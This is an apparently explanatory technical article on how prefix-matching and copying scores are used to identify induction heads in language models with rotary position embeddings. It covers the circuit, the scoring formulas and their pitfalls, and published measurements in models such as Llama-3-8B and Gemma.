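# Prefix-matching and copying scores for identifying induction heads in large language models with rotary position embeddings

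## What is an induction head, and what does rotary position embedding change?

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues repeated text. If a passage contains the tokens A B (a token is a word or a piece of one) and A appears again later, the head reads the B that followed the first A and makes B more likely as the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described such heads in two-layer toy models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that they may be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Its evidence was causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones.

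Researchers who study how language models work internally often want a list of a model's induction heads. The standard method is to feed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeat the sequence, and compute two scores for each head. The prefix-matching score measures whether the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The copying score measures whether the head then makes the model more likely to predict the token it attended to. Most large models now represent the order of tokens with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which directly affects where a head attends but not how it copies.

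### What an attention head does

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each position in the text has its own vector, a long list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token there. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next. The feed-forward blocks in each layer, called MLPs, process each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them.

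For position i, an attention head multiplies the residual-stream vectors by learned matrices to get much shorter vectors, often with 64 or 128 dimensions. Position i supplies a query, which encodes what to search for. Every position j up to and including i supplies a key, which encodes what a query could match there, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The attention logit for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension d. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. If three positions have logits 5, 1 and 1, the first gets about 96% of the attention. The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, multiplies that sum by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at position i.

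The head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values and output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and they stress that the two can be analyzed separately. Once the attention weight on a source token is fixed, the head's effect on the output logits depends only on that token.

A head can therefore show either prefix matching or copying without the other. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, meaning they raised the logits of the tokens they attended to. None of them was an induction head, because a one-layer model cannot have any.

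### The two-head circuit

This is because, at the second A in A B ... A, the head can easily build a query for "A", but a key built from the token B alone contains no information about the A before it. A head that compares tokens directly will therefore find the first A, which is one position too early.

Two heads in different layers solve this together. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that previous token to the current position's vector. The vector at B therefore encodes that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information and its query from the current token. At the second A, the query matches the key at B, so the head attends to B and its OV circuit raises the output logit of B. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition,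 since the output of one feeds the keys of the other.

They checked this account against the model's weights. If it is right, the QK circuit, traced through the previous-token head, should match each token with itself, and the OV circuit should map each token to a higher logit for the same token. Such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues, and in their model the eigenvalues of both circuits were overwhelmingly positive for every induction head. They treated this as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The heads still attended to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token.

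This is the smallest circuit that can perform induction, and real ones are often bigger. Some two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, which presumably lets an induction head match on more than one preceding token. Even in the original example, a corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The match length is the number of consecutive tokens before the current position that agree with those before the earlier occurrence, and heads may differ in how long a match they need.

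Often the current token, A, has not appeared earlier in the context. The head's attention weights must still add up to one, so it attends to an attention sink instead. The sink is usually the first token in the context, whose value vector is so small that attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to the first token for a typical prompt. This behavior is also hard to remove. In the experiments of *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), several heads kept using the first token even after the developers added a dedicated sink.

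### How RoPE enters the attention logit

The dot product of a query and a key, as described so far, does not depend on the order of the tokens, which a previous-token head needs. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that an attention head with no positional encoding cannot learn the previous-token pattern, while one with RoPE can learn it to any desired sharpness.

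RoPE comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, and by 2026 Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, could call it the de facto standard for large models. It splits the d dimensions of each query and key into d/2 pairs. Each pair is a rotary plane, and RoPE turns the vector in that plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Plane f turns at the rate

$$\theta_f = \text{base}^{-2f/d}, \qquad f = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1,$$

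in radians per token, where the base is a constant that the model's designers choose. When the head takes the dot product of a rotated query at position i and a rotated key at position j, the absolute positions cancel and only the offset Δ = i − j remains. For a single plane with query components (q₁, q₂) and key components (k₁, k₂), multiplying out the rotation gives

$$(q_1k_1 + q_2k_2)\cos(\theta_f\Delta) + (q_1k_2 - q_2k_1)\sin(\theta_f\Delta).$$

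With a and b for the two brackets, the whole attention logit is a sum over planes, the form in which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, write it (apart from the scaling by √d):

$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{f=0}^{d/2-1}\bigl[a_f\cos(\theta_f\Delta) + b_f\sin(\theta_f\Delta)\bigr].$$

The coefficients a and b represent how well the content of this query and this key agrees, and the cosines and sines represent the distance between their positions. At offset zero, the sum is the ordinary dot product.

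Each plane's rotation repeats every 2π/θ tokens. A head dimension of 128 gives 64 planes, and their periods span a very wide range. The two bases below are the original default and the larger value that Llama 3 uses.

| Plane f | Period at base 10,000 (tokens) | Period at base 500,000 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,440 |
| 48 | 6,280 | 118,000 |
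| 63 (slowest) | 54,000 | 2.6 million |

When a query and key agree perfectly in some plane, b is zero and the plane contributes a·cos(θΔ). With base 10,000 and an offset of 1,000 tokens, the slowest plane contributes 99% of its maximum, but plane 32 contributes −84%, so perfect agreement in content counts against the match. Raising the base to 500,000 changes plane 32's contribution to +16% at the same offset. The fastest plane reverses sign even at short range, contributing −99% at an offset of three tokens.

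RoPE does not necessarily make attention fade with distance, although Su and colleagues listed such a decay among its advantages. Each plane's term oscillates with distance at a constant amplitude, and the sum fades only if the terms start in phase and then drift out of phase. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and their co-authors showed that the decay appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, and that for random ones the expected logit is zero at every distance. For any given query and any chosen distance, some key makes the logit peak at that distance. How the offset affects a measured score therefore depends on which planes a particular head uses.

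### What the two heads need from RoPE

A previous-token head attends by position and can work without using content. In Gemma 7B, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and their co-authors found a previous-token head in the first layer that relied mostly on the fastest planes. This makes sense because only those planes change enough in one token to separate the previous position from its neighbours. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied all heads that always attend a fixed number of tokens back, including previous-token heads, where the offset is one. In these heads the queries and keys are nearly the same for every token, so the coefficients a and b hardly vary and the rotation alone determines where the attention goes. The pattern also appeared on randomly generated prompts, so the first half of the induction circuit should still work in tests that use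 random tokens.

An induction head, by contrast, should select its target by content, whether that target is 20 tokens back or 20,000. The slow planes suit this best. In Gemma 7B, most of the magnitude of the queries and keys is in those planes. When the same researchers trained 2-billion-parameter models with the rotation switched off in the slowest quarter of the planes, prediction improved slightly (a perplexity of 4.441 against 4.463 on Wikipedia text, where lower is better). Zhou and colleagues studied heads that retrieve distant content in a full-size model and could recover over 90% of the relevant tokens from a 16-dimensional projection of the unrotated queries and keys.

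None of these experiments examined induction heads separately, so the claim that induction heads rely on slow planes is an inference, though a fairly safe one. It may not hold for every head, since Wang and colleagues found that heads within Llama-3-8B differ widely in which planes they use, with some using nearly all of them and others mainly a few.

RoPE does not rotate the values that the head sums and passes through the output matrix. If the head puts a weight of 0.6 on B, it writes the same thing whether B is 20 tokens back or 20,000. RoPE therefore directly affects only prefix matching. Distance can still weaken the copying that an experimenter observes by reducing the head's attention to B.

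RoPE also rules out another way of building an induction head. In models that add a position vector to the residual stream, one head can retrieve the position of the earlier A, and a later head can attend to the position after it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotary models can't use this method because they keep position out of the residual stream. The natural way left is to use the information written by a previous-token head.

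### Two definitions under one name

The mechanistic definition of an induction head is the circuit described above, through which the head finds B. This definition comes from two-layer models without MLPs, where researchers can multiply the weight matrices together and inspect the product.

Olsson and colleagues wanted to study much larger models, so they chose a behavioural definition instead. They define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and raises the logit of the token it attends to. On ordinary text, a head could seem to perform induction when it merely attends to any earlier word that would plausibly come next, and random tokens rule this out. Olsson and colleagues added that real heads show both properties imperfectly and on a continuum, although a clear subset shows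 them far above chance.

The behavioural definition is practical for large models because testing it needs only a few runs of the model and a record of what each head attended to and wrote. Analysing the weights directly is harder. A key in the twentieth layer may contain contributions from every earlier head and MLP, and because the MLPs are nonlinear, the path to that key can't be written as a product of weight matrices. RoPE also applies a rotation between the query and key matrices, so their product is different at every offset and there is no single QK matrix whose eigenvalues one could inspect.

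The prefix-matching score remains the usual test for induction heads in large rotary models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applies it to every head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check that the heads under study are not induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) extends it to a model that handles both speech and text, using random sequences of either speech or text tokens, and describes the score as a proxy for identifying induction heads mechanistically.

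The prefix-matching and copying scores are a proxy because they measure what a head does on one unusual kind of input, not how it does it. If a head passes, the two-head circuit is a reasonable guess about the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues reported that many induction heads in large models do use K-composition with a previous-token head. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also says that the core principle carries over to larger models, but that the mechanism grows more complex with more layers and MLPs. Confirming the mechanism for any particular head in such a model would still require tracing its circuit.

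## How are the two scores computed?

Olsson and colleagues described how to compute both scores in an appendix, and most later studies adapt their method.

### The original protocol

For the prefix-matching score, the steps are:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones.
2. Repeat the 25 tokens four times in a row and put a start token in front, which makes 101 tokens.
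3. Run the model and record the head's attention weight for every pair of positions.
4. For each token in the second, third and fourth copies, take the weights on the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences.
5. Average these weights, and then average over 10 random sequences.

The copying score uses a different input, because it measures what the head writes wherever it happens to attend:

1. Draw 25 random tokens in the same way, but don't repeat them. (Olsson and colleagues also left out the start token here, by mistake, which lowers the scores of some working heads.)
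2. Run the model and take the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.
3. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final residual-stream vector into output logits. The result is the head's direct contribution to every token's logit, ignoring whatever later layers do with it.
4. Subtract the mean contribution, since adding a constant to every logit changes no probabilities. Then set all negative values to zero, an operation called a ReLU, so that only raised logits count.
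5. Compare the rise of the attended token with the rise of all tokens in the sample. This ratio lies between 0 and 0.5, and the last step rescales it to run from −1 to 1. Again, average over 10 sequences.

To illustrate the copying score, suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, A, B, C and D, all of them in the sample. The head attends to B and adds 3, 5, 1 and −1 to the logits of A, B, C and D. Subtracting the mean, 2, gives 1, 3, −1 and −3, and the ReLU leaves 1, 3, 0 and 0. These sum to 4, so B receives three quarters of the total increase.

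An ordinary share like this can reach 1, but the ratio has a ceiling of 0.5, most likely because its denominator adds B's rise to a total that already includes it. The ratio would then be 3/(3 + 4) = 0.43 in this example, and 0.5 for a head that raises only the attended token. Rescaling a ratio r as 4r − 1 gives the example head a copying score of 0.71.

If that reading is right, a score of zero is far above chance. A head that raises the logits of all 25 tokens in the sample equally has a ratio of 1/26 and a score of −0.85. A head scores above zero only if the attended token receives more than a third of the total rise in logits. Because of the ReLU, a head that lowers the attended token's logit while raising others scores −1, the same as one that leaves the attended token's logit unchanged and raises others. The description doesn't specify which token counts as attended when a head spreads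 its attention over several.

Many later studies skip the copying score, so they test only where their reported "induction heads" attend. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argued that prefix matching is enough because less relevant heads often copy strongly too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses both scores, but measures copying on the repeated sequence and replaces the ratio with a z-score.

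### The two-copy formula

Most recent studies also shorten the input to two copies. For a start token followed by two copies of N random tokens, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, write the prefix-matching score as

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{i,\;i-N+1},$$

where a with subscripts i and j is the attention weight from position i to position j. The start token is at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to N, and the second copy fills positions N + 1 to 2N. The token at position i in the second copy first appeared at i − N, so the token that followed it is at i − N + 1. All the weights in the sum have the same offset, N − 1, and lie on one diagonal stripe of the attention matrix.

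In this example, N = 3 and the sequence is A B C A B C after a start token. The table gives invented attention weights for one head. Each row is a position in the second copy, and its weights add up to one. The formula uses the weights in bold.

| Attending from | 0: start | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: A | 5: B | 6: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: A | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.65** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – |
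| 5: B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.75** | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| 6: C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The score is (0.65 + 0.75)/2 = 0.70. The remaining attention went mostly to the start token, which is the usual attention sink.

The formula leaves out the last row, although that row also contains a correct match. The token after the first C is the A at position 4, where the second copy begins, and its attention weight is 0.60. Including it would change the score to 0.67. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, sum over all 50 tokens of the second copy, so their last target is presumably the first token of that copy. One weight out of 50 barely changes the score, but it can explain why two implementations disagree in the third decimal place.

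### The off-by-one error

If the formula uses i − N instead of i − N + 1, it measures attention to the earlier copy of the same token. In the example, the weights one column further left are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08. Their mean is 0.06, so a head that scores 0.70 with the correct formula appears to do almost no prefix matching.

The opposite mistake is worse because a study that uses the wrong diagonal would label duplicate-token heads as induction heads. Duplicate-token heads attend to the earlier copy of the current token, so they score high on that diagonal.

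*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) defines both measures on the same repeated-random-token input. The study then replaced random tokens in ordinary text and tested how far restoring individual heads repaired the model's predictions. Across heads, this repair correlated at 0.16 with the duplicate-token score and −0.15 with the induction score. Both correlations are weak, but confusing the two diagonals would have reversed the sign.

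The original text makes this error easy to make. Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching as attention to previous tokens that "were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". In A B ... A, this literally describes whatever came before the first A. Their instructions for computing the score have the same problem, referring to the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that an induction head attends to previous instances of the present token, which would be the first A.

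According to the paper's change log, the authors corrected the definition in two places in September 2022 because it had referred to tokens that "were preceded by the current token". But B *was* preceded by A, so the old wording was right and the correction introduced the problem. The intended meaning is still clear, because the definition goes on to say that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next. With copies of 25 tokens, someone who implemented the various phrases literally would measure offsets of 24, 25 or 26 to the nearest earlier copy, and only 24 is correct. In the worked example, using an offset one too large gives a score of 0.08, most of it from attention to the start token.

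The later paper *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) contains similar wording. It correctly describes the score as attention to tokens identical to the one that should come next. However, its procedure averages the weight that each token places on "its immediately preceding occurrence in earlier repeats", which, taken literally, gives the duplicate-token score.

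It is hard to tell from the paper's results which version they computed, though the code would show it. Removing the three top-scoring heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its recall on patterned letter sequences by 75% to 77%. This shows that the heads matter, but all three letter tasks involve detecting that a letter occurs twice, and duplicate-token heads could help with that too. The mistake is probably only in the wording, since the paper takes much of its set-up from Crosbie and Shutova, who describe the right target.

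*Induction Mosaic*, a chart of the scores of about 40 open models, avoids the ambiguity by referring to attention to "the token after the previous copy of the current token". A simple safeguard in code is to compute both diagonals on a hand-made attention matrix, like the one above, and check that the correct one has the high values.

### What a perfect head scores

With two copies, a head that always puts all its attention on the correct token scores 1, but with four copies the maximum score depends on how the experimenter averages.

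Each earlier occurrence of a token is a correct target, so a token in the second copy has one correct target, a token in the third has two, and a token in the fourth has three. With N tokens per copy, there are N + 2N + 3N = 6N matching weights but only 3N positions to attend from. A perfect head puts all its attention on correct targets, so its matching weights add up to 3N.

Averaging all 6N weights therefore gives a perfect head a score of 0.5. Summing the weights for each attending position, then averaging over the 3N positions, gives it a score of 1. For R copies, the maximum score under the first method is 2/R.

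Olsson and colleagues say to average all matching entries, which, taken literally, limits the score to 0.5. Crosbie and Shutova also use four copies and also describe averaging the attention values, but they report scores as high as 0.98 in Llama-3-8B, so they must have summed the weights for each position before averaging. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* describes the summing explicitly. It uses four copies of 50 tokens, adds up all the matching attention, and divides by the 150 tokens in the last three copies.

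The averaged score is always exactly half the summed score, so a head that scores 0.3 with summing scores 0.15 with averaging. Both methods rank heads in the same order, but a fixed cut-off for one doesn't apply to the other.

Other choices do change the ranking. If the score counts only attention to the nearest earlier copy, a head that always attends there gets 1. A head that divides its attention equally among all the correct targets gets 1 in the second copy, 1/2 in the third and 1/3 in the fourth, for an average of 0.61, even though both heads do perfect prefix matching. This is a good reason to use only two copies, since each token in the second copy then has only one correct target.

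### Variants in current use

Studies also differ in the sequences they use. The shortest copies, at 8 to 20 tokens, are in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which follows heads as they form during training. The longest, at 1,000 tokens, are in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026). The table compares these with the original protocol and other versions. Where it lists no start token, the tokenizer may still have added one, since many do so automatically.

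| Study | Tokens per copy | Copies | Start token | Tokens drawn from | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | yes | vocabulary without most and least common | 10 |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | none mentioned | vocabulary without top and bottom 4% by frequency | 5 |
| Doan and colleagues | 50 | 4 | none mentioned | same | 5 |
| *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* | 50 | 4 | none mentioned | same, for text, speech or both | 25 |
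| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | none mentioned | uniform random tokens | 1,000 |
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | 50 | 2 | yes | middle of the vocabulary | 30 |
| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | 50 | 2 | yes | whole vocabulary | 40 |
| *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | 8–20 | 2 | none mentioned | model vocabulary | 100 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | none mentioned | commonly used tokens | not stated |

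The copy length probably matters most in a rotary model, because it fixes the distance at which the test measures attention. With two copies, the correct target is 49 tokens back for 50-token copies and 999 tokens back for 1,000-token copies. With four copies of 50 tokens, the correct targets are 49, 99 and 149 tokens back, so the score mixes all three distances.

Copy length also affects the scores of heads that need a longer match. Suppose a head attends correctly only when at least three preceding tokens also match. The first three tokens of the second copy don't meet this condition. They account for 3 of the 49 measured weights with 50-token copies and 3 of 7 with 8-token copies, so the head's maximum score falls from about 0.94 to 0.57.

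Doan and colleagues exclude the most frequent tokens to avoid frequency effects, and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* draws from the middle of the vocabulary to avoid special tokens. A more basic requirement is that no token should repeat within a copy, because a repeated token would have two possible continuations and the formula would count only one. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, 50 random draws contain a duplicate only about 1% of the time. But 1,000 draws contain about four duplicate pairs on average, so tokens for long copies should be drawn without replacement.

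The number of sequences varies the most but probably matters least. The original protocol gives 75 attending positions per sequence, or 750 in all, and Crosbie and Shutova's five longer sequences also give 750. If a head's attention to the target had a standard deviation of 0.3 across positions, an average over 750 independent positions would have a standard error of about 0.01. Positions in the same sequence aren't fully independent, so the real error is somewhat larger, but it is still small compared with the factor-of-two difference made by the choice of average. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) averaged over only four random seeds for Llama3-70B. That is probably enough to separate a strong head from an inactive one, but not to rank heads with similar scores.

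A score of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. Comparing heads within one study is much more reliable than comparing scores across studies.

### How the scores were validated

Olsson and colleagues checked both scores against measures that they computed directly from the weights, without running the model on the test sequences.

The copying score is computed from the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit, which tend to be positive when the head copies. It is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative.

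The prefix-matching check followed the two-head circuit. It first measured how strongly each head in an earlier layer attended to the previous token on an example text. It then used the model's weights to calculate how each earlier head's output would affect the later head's keys, and combined these effects, with more emphasis on heads that behaved more like previous-token heads. The trace of the combined matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is large and positive when a token's query matches keys at positions right after that same token.

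Both scores correlated well with their weight-based counterparts, but Olsson and colleagues showed this only for small attention-only models, which have no MLPs. This is strong evidence that the scores detect the intended mechanism in those models, because the two kinds of measurement could easily have disagreed. For example, a head that attends to the right token without relying on a previous-token head would have a high prefix-matching score but a low trace.

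A replication published alongside the paper tested the attention pattern more directly. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that researchers there took two-layer attention-only models and replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised version that attended only to the first token and to exact matches of the form A B ... A. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The pattern that the prefix-matching score rewards thus accounted for most of these heads' contribution, but about a quarter came from something else.

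There is much less evidence for large models. In their full-size models, Olsson and colleagues found that heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially among the highest-scoring heads. This is consistent with both scores detecting the same kind of head, but it only compares two behavioural measures and doesn't test the mechanism. The weight-based check for prefix matching covers only the direct route from a previous-token head to the induction head's keys, so it would miss routes through MLPs or several intermediate heads. A rotary model also has no single QK matrix to apply the check to.

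## What do the scores look like in large rotary models?

In large rotary models, a few heads score close to the maximum on prefix matching. The scores of the other heads are much less certain. In published results, about 97% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score below 0.3, but the average for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture, is 0.34.

### Earlier measurements in models without RoPE

Olsson and colleagues measured both scores in models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They reported, without giving numbers, that the distribution of scores was sharper in their small models than in their full-size ones, so large models presumably have more heads with intermediate scores. Their plots for the larger models highlight only about 100 heads each, chosen partly for their high scores, so the plots can't show what fraction of all heads does prefix matching.

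"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports both scores for three heads in its 13-billion-parameter model. A head that copies text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. A head that matches patterns of word categories scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying, and a head that helps with translation scored 0.85 and 0.20. If the copying ratio works as described above, the translation head's copying score of 0.20 means that the attended token receives about 43% of the total rise in logits, which is less than in the other two heads but still far above chance.

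Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, measured both scores for all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B. OPT adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the residual stream, so its heads could use the position-based form of induction that RoPE rules out. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this form in GPT-2, which also uses learned position vectors. The prefix-matching score can't distinguish position-based induction from the circuit that rotary models use, because both produce the same attention pattern.

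In OPT-66B, which has 64 layers, a small set of heads had high prefix-matching scores, all from layer 31 upwards. More heads had high copying scores, mostly from layer 41 upwards. Bansal and colleagues also ranked the heads by their importance for 14 language tasks and removed the least important first. The total prefix-matching score of the remaining heads fell sharply only after 40% of heads had been removed, but the total copying score fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads copy to some degree.

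### High-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, or roughly 30, had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or higher. The highest score was 0.98. InternLM2-20B, which has a Llama-style architecture and 2,304 heads, also had some heads with notably high scores. In both models, these heads were spread over many layers.

To test whether the high-scoring heads matter, Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% and then the top 3%. They replaced each head's output with its average over 500 samples of ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

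The model had to label sequences after seeing labelled examples. The prompt contained ten examples for tasks with two labels and twenty for tasks with four. In the repetition task, the model had to tell letter sequences like X H X H from random ones. In the word-pair tasks, it had to learn, for example, that a fruit followed by an animal gets one label and furniture followed by a profession gets another. The labels were meaningless words such as "Foo" and "Bar". The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

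| Model and task | All heads | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
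| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing the ten or so highest-scoring heads of Llama-3-8B lowered performance on the repetition task by 32 percentage points, compared with 5 points for random heads. On word pairs with two labels, removing the same ten heads had little effect, but removing the top 3% lowered performance by 30 points. The next twenty heads, whose scores go down to about 0.3, therefore contribute too, and counting only heads with scores near 1 would miss them.

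These results show that the heads matter, but possibly for some reason other than induction. Crosbie and Shutova tested this by leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, almost as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually hurt performance more than removal did, perhaps because a blocked head still attends to other tokens and produces misleading output. The blocked pattern was much looser than exact prefix matching, since it covered every token that had followed a label, a line break or a colon. The experiment is good evidence that these heads perform something like induction, but it doesn't test the exact behaviour that the score measures.

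The effect was smaller on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 92.5%. When the labels were replaced with "Foo" and "Bar", removing the top 1% reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads reduced it by only one point. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing random heads hurt performance slightly more than removing the top 1%. High-scoring heads seem to matter most when the model has to learn the labels from the prompt.

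A small demonstration on another rotary model also found only a few strong heads. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the Penzai software library, ran the model on a string of 20 random digits shown twice. Of the model's 448 heads, about six attended sharply to the correct digit, and the next few did so more diffusely. Redirecting the attention of four of the top six heads to the start token stopped the model from copying the digits, and restoring any one of the four let it copy again.

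These four heads had the first, fourth, fifth and sixth highest scores. The second and third were not in the set, so a higher score didn't mean a head was more important. The demonstration also shows that removing one head at a time can be misleading, because the remaining heads can compensate.

Studies have found induction heads at different depths in different models, so a search limited to certain layers could easily miss some. In Olsson and colleagues' 24-layer and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the layers, while in OPT-66B almost all were in the second half. The highest-scoring head in Llama-3-8B is in layer 15 of 32, and the candidates in Gemma 7B range from block 5 to block 21 of 28.

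### Four models tested with 1,000-token copies

Bajaj and colleagues compared four rotary models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They computed the prefix-matching score on two copies of 1,000 common tokens and reported the mean and standard deviation for each model.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.31 ± 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
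| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.45 ± 0.14 | 0.48 ± 0.13 |

They add that most heads within a model have similar scores, sometimes with gradual changes from layer to layer. This is very different from having a few high-scoring heads among many low-scoring ones.

They also removed heads in order of score and, for comparison, removed random heads from outside the top 300. The model read 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word at index 250. They measured the probability that the model gave to the word that had followed it in the list, and averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out associations between particular words. The table shows the results for the base models.

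| Base model | All heads | Top 100 removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

Only Gemma gave the correct word a substantial probability. Removing its 100 top-scoring heads nearly eliminated that probability, but so did removing 100 random ones. In Qwen, the two kinds of removal had opposite effects, as one would expect if the score identifies the right heads. Llama gave every word in the list almost the same probability. Removing up to 300 of its top-scoring heads barely changed that probability, while removing random heads raised it ninefold. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally work against induction.

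The results for removing more than 100 heads are less reliable. For the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the published probabilities after removing 150 heads match those after removing 250 to five decimal places, and those for 200 heads match those for 300. The same is true when random heads are removed. Removing another hundred heads should have changed at least some of these values.

Llama seems to have working induction heads despite its flat curve. In a second test, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a new list. The instruction-tuned Llama predicted the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. This fell to 0.28 without its top 50 heads, but only to 0.90 without 50 random ones. The first test was probably too hard for Llama because a single repeated word among 500 is weak evidence that a passage is about to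 repeat.

The second test also had exceptions. In base Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing the top 25 (0.46 against 0.54). In the instruction-tuned Qwen, removing the top 50 heads did far more damage than removing 50 random ones (0.00 against 1.00), but with 100 removed, the random heads did more damage. Overall, ranking heads by score does seem to identify those that help with copying. This evidence depends only on the order of the heads, so it would hold even if the scores were on the wrong scale.

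### Can both distributions be right?

Crosbie and Shutova's numbers imply that the average score in Llama-3-8B is at most about 0.32. That is the average if 3% of heads scored 0.98, the highest value they found, and all the others scored just under 0.3. Bajaj and colleagues report a higher value, 0.34, for Llama-3.1-8B.

The real average in Llama-3-8B is probably much lower. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.016 on four copies of 50 tokens and about 0.0007 on two copies of 1,000 tokens, where it would have many more tokens to attend to. The longer input should therefore have given most heads lower scores, yet the published scores are higher.

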